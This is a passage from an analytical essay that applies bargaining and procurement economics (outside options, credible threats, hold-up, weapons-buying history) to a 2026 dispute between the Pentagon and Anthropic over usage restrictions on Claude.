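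The effect of a side's fallback, meaning what it would have without a deal, also depends on why talks might end. In the lecture slides *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) compares a bargainer who can choose to leave with one who risks having an outside event end the talks. If an outside event can end them, any improvement in a side's fallback helps it, even if the fallback is much worse than the deal. If only the parties can end them, a poor fallback has no effect. Anthropic faced both kinds of pressure, since Trump intervened before the Pentagon's own deadline and agencies were canceling contracts during the talks, so the threat probably mattered in either model. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which made an impasse less harmful to the Pentagon.

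The evidence on real bargaining mostly favors the outside-option principle over the older practice of using exit payoffs. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions against each other and found that the principle performed well in comparison. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) studied four Austrian reforms that raised unemployment benefits for only some workers. Higher benefits make losing a job less painful, so under the standard Nash model each extra dollar of benefit should have raised the wages of people in work by 24 to 48 cents. The actual effect was less than one cent, and the researchers could rule out anything above three cents. Even workers likely to be unemployed for a long time got no noticeable raise.

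Austrian employees are very different from AI companies, and the reforms improved the employees' alternatives, whereas a designation makes a lab's alternatives worse. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every dollar of threatened harm lowers the price by fifty cents.

### Bargaining over restrictions

The same calculation can include usage restrictions if each side can put a value on them. Suppose the agency values the uses it has to give up under the lab's restrictions at 15, and the lab values keeping the restrictions at 60. If the lab dropped them, some staff would resign, some customers would leave, and the company would give up part of what it thinks it exists to do.

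A deal with the restrictions is then worth 80 − 15 = 65 to the two sides together, and a deal without them is worth 80 − 60 = 20. If talks break down, they have 40 between them. They should therefore sign the restricted deal, which at a price of 42.5 leaves each side 12.5 better off than if talks broke down. No price would make the unrestricted deal acceptable to both, because the lab would need at least 90 to cover its costs and match what it could earn elsewhere, and the agency would still pay no more than 70.

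The agency now threatens a designation that a court might strike down. If the courts uphold it with probability p, the lab's expected payoff from breakdown is 10 − 40p, and the two sides' combined expected payoff is 40 − 40p. The unrestricted deal is worth 20 to the two sides together, so it beats breakdown only when p is above ½. If p is ¾, for example, they could agree on an unrestricted deal at a price of 65. The lab would lose 15 on that deal, but it would expect to lose 20 by refusing.

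The two sides would still choose the restricted deal, because it is worth 45 more in total than the unrestricted one, however likely the designation is to survive. Even if the courts were certain to uphold the designation, Nash's solution would be the restricted deal at a price of 22.5. The agency would use its threat to get a discount and would leave the restrictions in place.

An agency that insists on removing the restrictions must therefore differ from the one in the example. It may have ruled out the restricted deal in advance, as Hegseth did with his January order on AI contracts. Or the restrictions may reduce the deal's value by far more than 15. If the agency fears that every other supplier will ask for the same terms, it might put the loss at 70. The restricted deal would then be worth only 10, less than breakdown, and without a threat the two sides would be right to walk away.

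The agency also cannot observe whether dropping the restrictions would really cost the lab 60. If the cost were only 10, the unrestricted deal would be worth 70, and the agency could pay the lab to drop them. The lab would still want the agency to believe the cost was 60, so that it could charge more. The agency may be pushing hard to find out the true cost. Osborne notes that in the basic haggling model, where each side knows everything about the other, the bargainers accept the first offer without delay. Michael and Amodei emailed for three months, so at least one of the model's assumptions does not hold for them. Since the 1980s, economists have mostly explained failed negotiations by what each side does not know about the other's preferences.

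### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The ½ threshold assumes that both sides are risk neutral, meaning they treat an even chance of losing 40 the same as a certain loss of 20. If a designation could ruin a company, the company would probably give in below that threshold. The two sides may also disagree about p. A lab whose lawyers are confident of winning will hold out against a threat that the agency considers overwhelming.

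The example also assumes that the two sides can settle their differences with money. Suppose a budget or procurement rule fixes the price at 50. Signing the unrestricted deal would then leave the lab with 50 − 20 − 60 = −30, which is as bad as a designation that is certain to survive. The lab would refuse if there were any chance that the designation would not survive. An agency that wants a lab to give up something it values may therefore do better with a flexible budget than with a harsher threat.

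If the two sides can't exchange money, the rule of equal gains no longer applies. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own scale of satisfaction and Jack gains 5 on his, but the scales are separate, so the two gains can't be compared. Swapping a usage restriction for access to classified work is more like this barter than like haggling over a price.

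The agency's disagreement payoff is fixed at 30 in this calculation. If an upheld designation would also lower the agency's payoff by 20, the two sides' combined payoff from breakdown falls, and the unrestricted deal gives them more in total once p is above ⅓. But the agency would then have less reason to carry out the threat.

The example also has only two parties. In the basic model, when three or more parties must all agree, almost any division of the gains can be a stable outcome if they are patient enough. This makes the theory harder to apply to a deal that needs the approval of the Pentagon, the White House and the lab.

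### Would the agency carry out its threat?

Carrying out the earlier threat, which would hurt both sides, would cut the agency's own payoff from 30 to 10. If the lab has already refused, the agency gains nothing in this negotiation by taking that loss. A lab that realizes this can ignore the threat, and the price goes back from 40 to 50.

Game theorists discard threats that the person making them would not want to carry out when the time came, a test they call subgame perfection. Binmore points out that "to announce a commitment is not to make a commitment", and credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that commitments need something to enforce them. A public deadline helps because backing down is embarrassing. A written policy that officials cannot easily waive also helps, as does an order the president has already given.

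The danger is that both sides do this. In another of Nash's models, two bargainers each make a single demand that they cannot take back. If the demands add up to more than the available gain, both get only their disagreement payoffs. Vincent Crawford later studied bargainers who can retreat from their demands but do not know in advance how much they will lose by doing so. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, Crawford found that such talks can end in an impasse, and that increasing that loss does not necessarily make an impasse less likely. Hegseth's order and deadline committed the Pentagon, and Amodei's public refusal committed Anthropic. Each commitment may have been sensible on its own, but together they left little room for a deal.

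A threat that isn't worth carrying out in one negotiation can be worth carrying out for a buyer with several suppliers. Suppose that the agency also buys from three other labs, and that each would accept a price 10 lower after seeing the first lab designated. Carrying out the designation would then cost the agency 20 and save it 30. On this account, the agency punishes the first lab partly as an example to the others, so it may want to go ahead even after losing hope of changing that lab's mind.

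Reputation can also hurt the agency, because other labs may conclude that selling to the government is risky and ask for higher prices or avoid sensitive work. The lab's reputation matters too, because if the lab drops its restrictions under threat, other customers and other governments learn that threats work on it. Either side can therefore have good reason to fight over a contract even if it will lose much more in the fight than the contract is worth.

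### Hold-up and contracts with gaps

The example so far leaves out what the two sides spend before they sign. Preparing a model for classified work takes vetting, special training and staff with clearances, and much of that has no other use. The economist Oliver Williamson studied investments like this, which lose their value if the relationship ends. Once one side has invested, the other can demand better terms with the threat, in Harrison's words, "Pay me – or I will hurt you more than you can hurt me." Economists call this hold-up.

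Suppose the lab has to spend 30 on a special version of its model before the agency can use it. The project is still worth doing, because it yields 80 − 30 = 50, more than the 40 the two sides would have without it. At a price of 65, the lab would end up with 15 and the agency with 35, so each would be 5 better off. But once the lab has spent the 30, it cannot recover the money by walking away, so the agency can reopen the talks and bring the price back down to 50. The lab then ends up with 0, less than the 10 it could have earned from other customers. A lab that foresees this will not build the special version, and both sides will miss out on the gain of 5.

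The agency can be the victim too if it redesigns its work around one lab's model, because switching to another becomes expensive. If the expense of switching cuts the agency's disagreement payoff from 30 to 10, the price rises from 50 to 60. Smith describes this mutual dependence as a normal feature of defense work when a facility can only serve the defense department. This dependence gives governments a reason to make things themselves instead of buying them. In Harrison's account, competing suppliers give the buyer a better alternative in such a dispute, and a diversified business does the same for the supplier.

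Frontier labs are less exposed to hold-up than a shipyard that can only build submarines, because most of the cost of training a model goes into abilities that commercial customers also pay for. The government can hold up a lab only over what the lab invested specially for government work. For Anthropic, that included Claude Gov and 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon demanded new terms after both were in place. This fits the hold-up pattern, although the demand arose in talks about a new use of Claude, on the unclassified portal.

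A contract that settled everything in advance would prevent hold-up, but nobody can write one because nobody can foresee every situation. It therefore matters who has control rights, meaning the right to decide what the contract doesn't cover, according to a summary of the economist Oliver Hart's work by Social Science Space, a website about social research. The party with control is harder to hold up, so it is more willing to invest. Hart developed this theory with Sanford Grossman and John Moore.

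Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) describes how Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the theory to public services such as prisons and schools. The government cannot specify every aspect of quality in a contract, and a provider may find ways to cut costs. Whoever has the control rights decides whether to make those cuts, even if quality suffers.

An AI contract mainly leaves open what the buyer will do with the product. The "any lawful use" clause gives the agency control over every legal use that nobody foresaw at signing. A usage restriction gives the lab some control over one category of uses, including whether to allow exceptions. Control over future uses can therefore be worth fighting over even when the buyer has no plans for them, which is what the Pentagon said.

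In Hart's framework, that control should go to the side whose investment matters more, which is hard to judge here. The lab may be less willing to build special versions for the military if the agency has control, and the agency may be less willing to depend on the model in operations if the lab has it. The framework also leaves out who has the legitimate authority to decide how a country fights.

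### Principles that money cannot buy off

Everything above treats the lab's objection as a cost of 60 that a large enough payment would cover, but some people would not give up their principles for any payment. Nash's theory assumes that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. This assumption excludes anyone who would refuse even a tiny chance of helping to build an autonomous killing machine, however large the reward.

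If a lab will never drop its restrictions and an agency will never accept them, no deal is possible and there are no gains to divide. The agency cannot create a deal by threatening the lab, and carrying out the threat only adds to the damage. The agency might still carry it out to warn other suppliers.

Both sides in the real dispute presented their positions as matters of principle, but Anthropic's earlier concessions and Michael's "very close" email suggest that they had more room to bargain than they admitted in public. Outsiders can't easily tell a lab that would never concede a point from one that would concede it for a good enough offer, so a lab that is willing to deal gains by claiming that its position is a matter of principle.

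## What has weapons buying shown about the power of a single buyer?

Weapons makers, like AI labs, know things that the Pentagon cannot easily check, including what their work costs. The Pentagon has for decades been the only American customer for fighter aircraft, missiles and warships, and its long record shows how a single buyer fares against a few well-informed sellers. Being the only buyer has helped it less than textbook economics would predict, and it has often done best when it could threaten to buy something else.

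### From several bidders to one supplier

Most big weapons programs start with a contest. *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) for the Pentagon, describes the usual pattern. Two firms, occasionally more, compete for the contract to turn a concept into a finished design. The winner then builds the weapon in yearly batches, called lots, for as long as 20 years. The Pentagon negotiates the price of each lot with that firm alone.

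The F-22 fighter program began as a competition and became a bilateral monopoly, with one buyer and one seller. Seven teams of contractors submitted proposals in the mid-1980s, reportedly spending about $100 million each of their own money. The Pentagon paid Lockheed and Northrop about $700 million each to build prototypes, then chose Lockheed. By 2004, when the Pentagon negotiated the first full-rate lot of 24 aircraft, no other company was set up to build an F-22.

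The company that wins a weapons contract gains leverage partly from its specialized plant. A production line for one fighter has few other uses, but the Pentagon can't get that fighter from any other line, so each side can use the other's dependence to demand better terms. The contractor also knows its own costs better than the Pentagon does. A sole supplier can therefore ask for more than it needs and still get the contract, an extra that Smith calls an "information rent". The supplier is also hard to replace because it holds the intellectual property and unwritten know-how. Smith reports that in 2021 the Pentagon held a competition for 90% of its contracts by number, but for only 15 to 40% in major weapons systems.

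The buyer has leverage too. Congress approves the money each year, so the Pentagon can order fewer units or cancel the program, which may leave the contractor with no customer. Few private investors would risk the cost of developing a weapon with only one possible buyer, which is one reason the government usually pays for development. In a pioneering 1962 study of the economics of weapons buying, cited by Dominy and colleagues, Peck and Scherer named nylon, color television and the jet airliner as the commercial products of the 1950s closest to weapons in development cost. Government money went into two of the three.

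### Why contractors earn more than they could elsewhere

According to Dominy and colleagues, several studies over 25 years found that contractors in the production phase earn more than they could on similarly risky work elsewhere. Economists call this excess a rent. A textbook monopsonist, or single buyer, would leave a contractor only the minimum profit it needs to stay in business.

*Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (Rogerson 1994) treats weapons buying as a set of incentive problems, between the government and its contractors and within the government itself. One of these problems produces the rents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lot costs 90 to build and the Pentagon agrees to a fixed price of 100. If the contractor then finds a way to build it for 80, its profit doubles from 10 to 20. Fighters take two or three years to build, so nobody knows the true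 cost of this lot when the two sides negotiate the next one, which also sells for 100. The Pentagon doesn't learn of the lower cost until the third or fourth lot, when it brings the price down to about 90. The contractor has kept the savings for a few years without misreporting its costs. Economists call this delay "regulatory lag".

In an earlier paper, Rogerson described these rents as prizes for innovation. Firms put their best engineers and sometimes their own money into a design contest because the winner can expect years of good profits. The Pentagon pays out the prize one lot at a time and can stop by ordering less, so the contractor has a reason to keep it satisfied. A sensible buyer might therefore choose to pay high profits, so they don't prove that the Pentagon is weak. It is unclear how much innovation the Pentagon gets in return. Dominy and colleagues found no empirical work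 on how much reinvested profits add to innovation.

### What the mergers of the 1990s changed

After the Cold War, the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge. At a dinner in 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry executives that coming budget cuts would endanger many of their companies. Between 1990 and 1998, the number of prime contractors making tactical missiles fell from 13 to 3, according to Smith. The five largest contractors' share of the Pentagon's contract dollars rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000.

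Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, examined how consolidation among defense contractors changed the way the Pentagon bought. They sorted 4.3 million contract actions from fiscal years 1985 to 2001 into 97 product markets, such as guided missiles. For each market and year, they calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for a market split equally among ten firms.

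Comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones could mislead. If one firm discovers a much better production method, for example, it wins more business, and officials may also stop asking for rival bids. Carril and Duggan therefore looked at four large mergers and calculated how much each would have raised the index in each market if nothing else had changed. This predicted rise is twice the product of the two merging firms' market shares.

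Lockheed's merger with Martin Marietta in 1995 should have raised concentration much more in some weapons markets than in others. In the market for weapons such as guns, Martin Marietta had about 21% of sales and Lockheed had 0.02%, so the concentration index should have risen by only 0.0001. In guided missiles, Lockheed had about 22% and Martin Marietta 5%, so it should have risen by 0.02. If mergers change how the Pentagon buys, its contracts for missiles should change more than its contracts for guns.

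Firms might also merge where they already expect competition to fade, which would produce the same pattern. Carril and Duggan tested this using the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the Justice Department blocked in 1998 with the Pentagon's support. Contracts without competition did not increase in markets where that merger would have raised concentration, so the mergers that went ahead probably caused the effect.

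Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger of two firms, each with 10% of a market, would raise the share of dollars that the Pentagon awards without competition or after a single bid by 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42%. It would also move 5.1 percentage points of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Cost-plus contracts averaged 15.1% of spending, so this is an increase of about a third, though the estimate is less certain than the one for competition.

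Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in costs on any of their measures, even though federal officials regard both kinds of contract as prone to waste. If anything, spending fell in the markets where the mergers raised concentration most. Contract modifications, which are often a sign of expensive renegotiation, became less common. Carril and Duggan also followed 194 major weapons programs, 118 of them run by contractors that merged. Total costs on the merged contractors' programs rose 1 to 2% relative to the others, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

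### Was it buyer power?

Carril and Duggan infer that the Pentagon's buying power stopped the merged firms from charging more. Lockheed Martin gets about 70% of its revenue from the US government, and a contractor that overcharges on one program may lose the next. Their inference is plausible, but they did not measure buying power directly. They acknowledge that the mergers may have made the firms more efficient, or that quality may have fallen in ways the data do not capture, for instance if a contractor cut back on field testing. A more direct test would check whether prices rose less where the Pentagon is almost the only customer than where it is one of many.

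The finding is also weaker than it sounds. The contract records do not include quantities, so lower spending could mean that the Pentagon bought less. The margin of error on the program costs is wide enough to include an increase of roughly 13%. The program comparison also mostly covers weapons that the Pentagon was already buying from a single supplier. A merger removes a bidder from future contests, but these programs had no competing supplier to lose, so their costs might have stayed flat even if the Pentagon had no unusual power.

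Carril and Duggan suggest that the merged firms may have used a stronger bargaining position to push the risk of overruns onto the government through the shift to cost-plus contracts. If so, the Pentagon conceded some terms but not price, and terms are what it has been fighting over with Anthropic. But Smith notes that a cost-plus contract makes a sole supplier reveal its costs, so the Pentagon may have had its own reason to prefer that kind of contract.

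In an essay quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Does the DOD have monopsony power in defense markets?*, First Lieutenant David Day argues that the Pentagon's monopsony power is weak in practice. A textbook monopsonist lowers the price by buying less. The Pentagon can't do this freely, because foreign threats and domestic politics largely determine how much it buys. Its suppliers also have to earn enough to keep producing at the level it needs. When suppliers work in teams, it is harder to see what each one spends.

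Politics may weaken a single buyer more when that buyer is a government than when it is a private company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that politics plays such a large role in the weapons industry because the government is the only buyer, and that one result is factories the country doesn't need.

A supplier has less to fear from a single buyer that keeps it in business, as the US Navy has done with its destroyer builders. Two shipyards, Bath Iron Works and Ingalls, used to compete each year on price to build destroyers. In 1994 the Navy began dividing the ships between them to balance their workloads, though it kept some pressure on price by paying a higher fee to the lower bidder. When it later gave Bath all three ships of a newer class, it gave Ingalls a batch of older-type destroyers to make up for the loss.

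The industry has described the relationship differently. A study commissioned by the Aerospace Industries Association (1973), a trade group, described the government as having "wide-ranging powers to dictate the terms" on which companies bid, design and deliver. Contractors have an interest in presenting themselves as the weaker side. But Day was writing mainly about prices and the association about rules, so both could be right. Driessnack (2025), in *Defense Market(s)*, makes a similar distinction, describing the Pentagon as a monopsonist with "exceptional control as the sovereign". The Pentagon can change the rules of the market even when it has trouble getting a low price.

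### What the buyer can do about it

One remedy is a second source: the Pentagon pays another firm to learn to make the same weapon or an equivalent, then divides each year's order according to the two firms' bids. In 1984 the Air Force brought in General Electric because it was unhappy with the reliability of Pratt & Whitney's engine for the F-15 and F-16 fighters. It got more reliable engines and better warranties from both companies. General Electric already had a suitable engine from the B-1 bomber, which made the competition cheaper to set up.

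The Navy had less success with the engine for its F/A-18 fighter. This time General Electric was the original maker, and it had little reason to give Pratt & Whitney detailed instructions. This competition ranked second to last in savings among 12 Navy programs in a 1990 study summarized by Dominy and colleagues. The best programs in that study saved 16% or more, after subtracting the cost of setting up the second supplier. Some savings may come from lowering inflated prices, since the original maker of the Sparrow missile appears to have kept prices artificially high until a competitor arrived.

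It is unclear whether second sourcing saves money overall. A 1990 review found that almost all earlier studies reported much lower unit prices but left out startup costs. A later review concluded that the savings disappear once those costs are included. Second sourcing works best when orders are large, setting up another producer is cheap, and a single producer would gain little efficiency from practice. It also splits Rogerson's prize between two firms, so firms may try less hard to win the design contest. The Pentagon was developing a second engine for the F-35 fighter but canceled it in 2011 for lack of funding.

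The Pentagon can also threaten to buy a different product. In the early 1990s the C-17 military transport was late, over budget and underperforming. In December 1993 the Pentagon put the program on probation for two years and invited offers of existing aircraft. Boeing offered a version of its 747 freighter. The C-17 program improved, and its final 100 planned aircraft cost $21.8 billion, compared with an IDA estimate of $26.3 billion and an Air Force estimate of $22.9 billion. The Pentagon then shelved the 747 option. The threat was credible because the 747 already existed and could do much of the C-17's job.

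Cost audits and profit rules have done less. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act, contractors must certify that their cost data are current, accurate and complete, and they risk prosecution if they knowingly inflate the figures. Other rules set a range of allowable fees according to the contractor's risk and investment. These rules help the government recover cost savings eventually, but they do not remove the regulatory lag. They also give contractors a reason not to cut costs, because a firm that does so today will negotiate its future fees from a lower base.

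Data rights, meaning permission to use and share a contractor's technical data, are the remedy with the most obvious gaps. The military needs these rights to maintain its own equipment, according to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. None of the five programs that GAO reviewed fully met the Pentagon's policy on planning for intellectual property, MeriTalk reported. Maintainers of the F/A-18 spent years trying to get the rights to data on one type of cable, and ended up taking the part from grounded aircraft, according to Military Times (2025). The military is partly at fault. An audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that three of four Air Force program offices could not show how they had checked what data they needed, MeriTalk reported. The best time to demand the data is before the contract is awarded, while firms are still competing, but the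 military may not know which parts it will need data for until decades later.

In July 2026 the Marine Corps' second-in-command told Congress that contractors' limits on repair data were still causing "significant" issues (Roll Call, *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines 'significant' issues*, 2026). A month earlier the House Armed Services Committee had added a right-to-repair amendment to its annual defense bill (Ripon Advance, *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Contractors fear losing revenue and control of their intellectual property, and Jovovic's *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (2026) still described the issue as contentious in late October.

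Limits on repair data resemble the usage restrictions in AI contracts, because in both cases a supplier's terms limit what the military can do with something it has paid for. The Pentagon has put up with the repair limits for years, perhaps because it had no other supplier.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Weapons makers have almost no civilian buyers for their main products, though many also have other business. Driessnack puts the defense share of revenue at 59% for RTX, formerly Raytheon, and 44% for Boeing. Boeing still can't sell a canceled fighter to an airline. By contrast, the government is a frontier lab's sole buyer only for special versions such as Claude Gov.

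Dominy and colleagues exclude largely commercial products from their study because they think such products differ from weapons much more than they resemble them. Driessnack warns against comparing traditional weapons makers with SpaceX and Palantir, whose market values depend on expected commercial sales. Both cautions apply to AI labs. The government also pays for most weapons development, so it has a claim to the resulting data, but it has no such claim to a model trained with private money.

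Weapons also change slowly. The B-52 bomber entered service in 1955, and the Air Force hopes to fly it until 2050. The C-130 transport entered service in 1956 and is still in production. The company that wins a contest for a product like this may be the only supplier for a generation. AI models and suppliers can change within months. Anthropic followed its Mythos model with Mythos 5 after about two months, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in about six months.

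According to lecture slides from the University of Warwick, rapid technological change gives competitors openings to enter a defense market. For the Pentagon, this means a rival model may soon be good enough to replace the one it uses. But a model already on its networks also goes out of date quickly, so the Pentagon needs at least one lab to be willing to supply the next one.

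## How much do the government and the labs need each other?

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about 26 hours, so it could easily afford to lose the contract.

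Revenue measures only one kind of dependence. A company that sells little to the government may still need its permission to export a product or sell shares, and the military may rely on a model for its daily work even if it spends little on it.

### What federal sales are worth to the labs

The $200 million that Anthropic announced was only a ceiling. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the ceiling, when it signed OpenAI's equivalent award, according to its contract notice. If the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full amount in equal quarterly installments over two years, each would have been about 0.15% of the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

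Pentagon money also reaches Anthropic indirectly, through contractors that pay for Claude and use it in military work. In March 2026 Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, gave the California court an estimate that covers both direct and indirect revenue. Rao wrote that "hundreds of millions" of dollars of 2026 revenue would be at risk if customers stopped using Claude in their work for the Pentagon but kept using it for other work, according to The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. Anthropic was asking the court for help at the time, so it had no reason to understate the figure.

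Even $900 million would be about 3% of the company's combined revenue for the second and third quarters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports 45% growth in the third quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of roughly $11.6 billion. The comparison is rough because Rao made the estimate before much of that growth, and the Pentagon business might also have grown if the relationship had survived.

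Anthropic doesn't depend heavily on any one customer. According to Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, no customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together made up about 25%. If the federal government counts as one customer, its direct purchases were at most 10% of revenue, and probably far less, based on Rao's estimate.

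The proportions are similar at OpenAI. The market research firm TBR, in *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, compares a $200 million award with OpenAI's rumored annual revenue rate of $25 billion in early 2026 and gets 0.8%. But $200 million is the most the award can pay over two years, so the yearly share is at most 0.4%. For Google, $100 million a year is about 0.03% of the roughly $350 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2024.

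TBR argues that the labs compete for such small contracts because the larger gain is strategic. With Anthropic out, OpenAI becomes the default substitute for defense buyers, which should bring it follow-on contracts and support its valuation. The labs may also want government employees to get used to their products. When the General Services Administration made its government-wide agreement for Claude, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that agencies should not have to choose "between capability and affordability" (GSA, 2025). A company that badly needed federal money would probably not have led with a low price.

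Anthropic says it also lost "several hundred million dollars in revenue" when it chose to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is about the size of the Pentagon-related revenue in Rao's estimate, so Anthropic could probably afford to lose that revenue too. This makes it more believable that Anthropic would refuse a contract on principle.

### What else the labs need from Washington

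The state has much more influence over the labs' other income. A rule that reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 1% would cost it $170 million in three months, nearly the full ceiling of its Pentagon contract. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company devoted about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing to threats to its business, including the Pentagon dispute and possible nationalization.

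The export controls of June 2026 showed how quickly the government could affect commercial sales. According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the Commerce Department's order barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it led to a shutdown for everyone, presumably because Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality.

The labs also need a lot of computing power. Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion in commitments to buy it, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing to pay for it. Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million operating loss in the third, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term computing.

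Federal export rules determine which foreign companies can buy the most advanced chips. Tight rules leave more chips for American labs and slow their Chinese competitors. The labs also need electricity and permission to build data centers, but the federal government shares control over both with states, towns and utilities. A president can speed up a project on federal land more easily than one waiting for a local grid connection.

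Pressure can also reach a lab through its investors. In March Rao described a loop in which customers avoid a company that seems short of money, and investors avoid a company that is losing customers. By then Anthropic had earned a little over $5 billion in total, spent more than $10 billion on training and running models, and raised more than $60 billion in outside funding. It could not yet pay for its own growth, so a loss of confidence could have stopped it from training its next model.

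By October Anthropic was much safer from a threat that might have crippled it in March. Mowshowitz, summarizing the filing, reports that the company had raised $141 billion in total, still had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, roughly 300 times the Pentagon ceiling. It can't go ahead until the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, lets the registration take effect, but Anthropic already had a large reserve.

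Government security approvals are valuable to the labs mainly for selling to the government, so a lab needs them only as much as it needs those sales. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration approved Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified government data, and Anthropic already had its Top Secret clearance when the dispute began.

Labs need the government's help to protect their models from theft. A thief who copies a model's weights has the product, and a private company is poorly placed to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. The government can warn a lab of an attack, prosecute the thieves and impose sanctions on whoever hired them. Labs probably need this help more as their models become more capable. But the government needs to protect them for its own sake, because a stolen American model would help a rival military too. The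 government could hardly withhold protection from one lab as a punishment without hurting itself.

Amodei's conduct in March suggests that Anthropic cared about more than the contract and wanted to keep its relationship with the government from getting worse. Days before the company sued the government over the designation, he publicly apologized for the tone of the leaked memo about OpenAI and the administration, and Anthropic put the apology on its website.

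### What the Pentagon had built on Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic described Claude as "extensively deployed" across the Pentagon and other national security agencies for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. It also said it was the first frontier lab to deploy models at the national laboratories, government research centers, some of which are responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic had an interest in sounding indispensable, but the California court also found that defense contractors included Claude in products they sold to the government or used it to build them.

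The main case of the government depending on a lab is Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence system. The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced that they were cutting Anthropic off. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and The Next Web reported that the system ran Claude at the time. The Pentagon therefore went to war using a supplier it had just called a security risk. The six-month phase-out makes sense, because the Pentagon could hardly remove Claude from a targeting system in the first week of a war.

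The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, before today's language models existed, and the system combines several kinds of software with data from drones and satellites, so relying on Maven is not quite the same as relying on Claude. Claude may have sped up analysis that officers could have done more slowly without it. Outsiders don't know how much slower that work would have been, which is the real measure of what the Pentagon stood to lose.

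Other agencies found Claude easy to drop. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Department of Homeland Security soon blocked it with firewalls. These agencies could probably manage without Claude for a while or use another chatbot.

Work that depended more closely on the model was harder to move. The agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause projects that used Claude, so some work stopped instead of switching to another model. Health department staff were told on March 2, after the president had ordered the model's removal, to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so the department apparently did not already have a list of those dependencies.

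According to Michael, the Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified work, though Maven switched sooner. Engineers replacing a model have to rewrite prompts tuned to the old one, check whether the new one makes different mistakes, and put the result through security testing. Palantir's platform may have made the switch easier, because analysts could keep the same screens while the model behind them changed.

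Contractors bore part of the cost. Several of their trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray" in a brief that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. To keep their Pentagon contracts, some members had to reengineer the products they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. The Pentagon imposed these costs without paying them directly, though contractors will presumably try to recover some of the money by charging more later.

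The change would have been harder if Anthropic had resisted it. Anthropic says it offered to keep supplying its models during a transition "for as long as required", on the terms it had already proposed. Even if it had refused, the copies already on classified networks would have kept working, because Anthropic cannot switch them off. The seven months therefore reflect an orderly replacement, in which the old model kept running while engineers tested the new ones. If the military suddenly lost access to a model it used through a cloud service, it would face a gap before a replacement was ready.

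Replacing a model should cost less next time. The Pentagon now has agreements with several suppliers for its classified networks, and engineers who have had to remove one model have a reason to build systems that accept more than one. This resembles having a second source in weapons buying, where another supplier can make the same product, but the startup cost is lower because the rival labs had already paid to develop their models for other customers.

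### Would another model do?

Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude was exceptional and that the Pentagon had other vendors, and both remarks were fair. Several competitors were close enough to Claude to replace it within the year.

The lead among the labs also changes quickly. In early June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which was as much about business as about models, put Anthropic in "pole position", ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX. It warned that the lead "could be fleeting", particularly since Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand its own AI work. By the fall, Mowshowitz described a "rough patch" in the practical quality of Anthropic's models over the third quarter, when users disliked several versions of its Opus model and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. That fits Michael's report that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT.

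The lead therefore lasted a few months, while the Pentagon took about seven months to change models. A buyer that always switched to the leading model would often finish after another lab had passed it. It does better to keep several models approved and accept that the one it uses will sometimes be second best. This weakens the leading lab's bargaining position, because a lead that will be gone by the time the customer finishes switching isn't worth a large concession.

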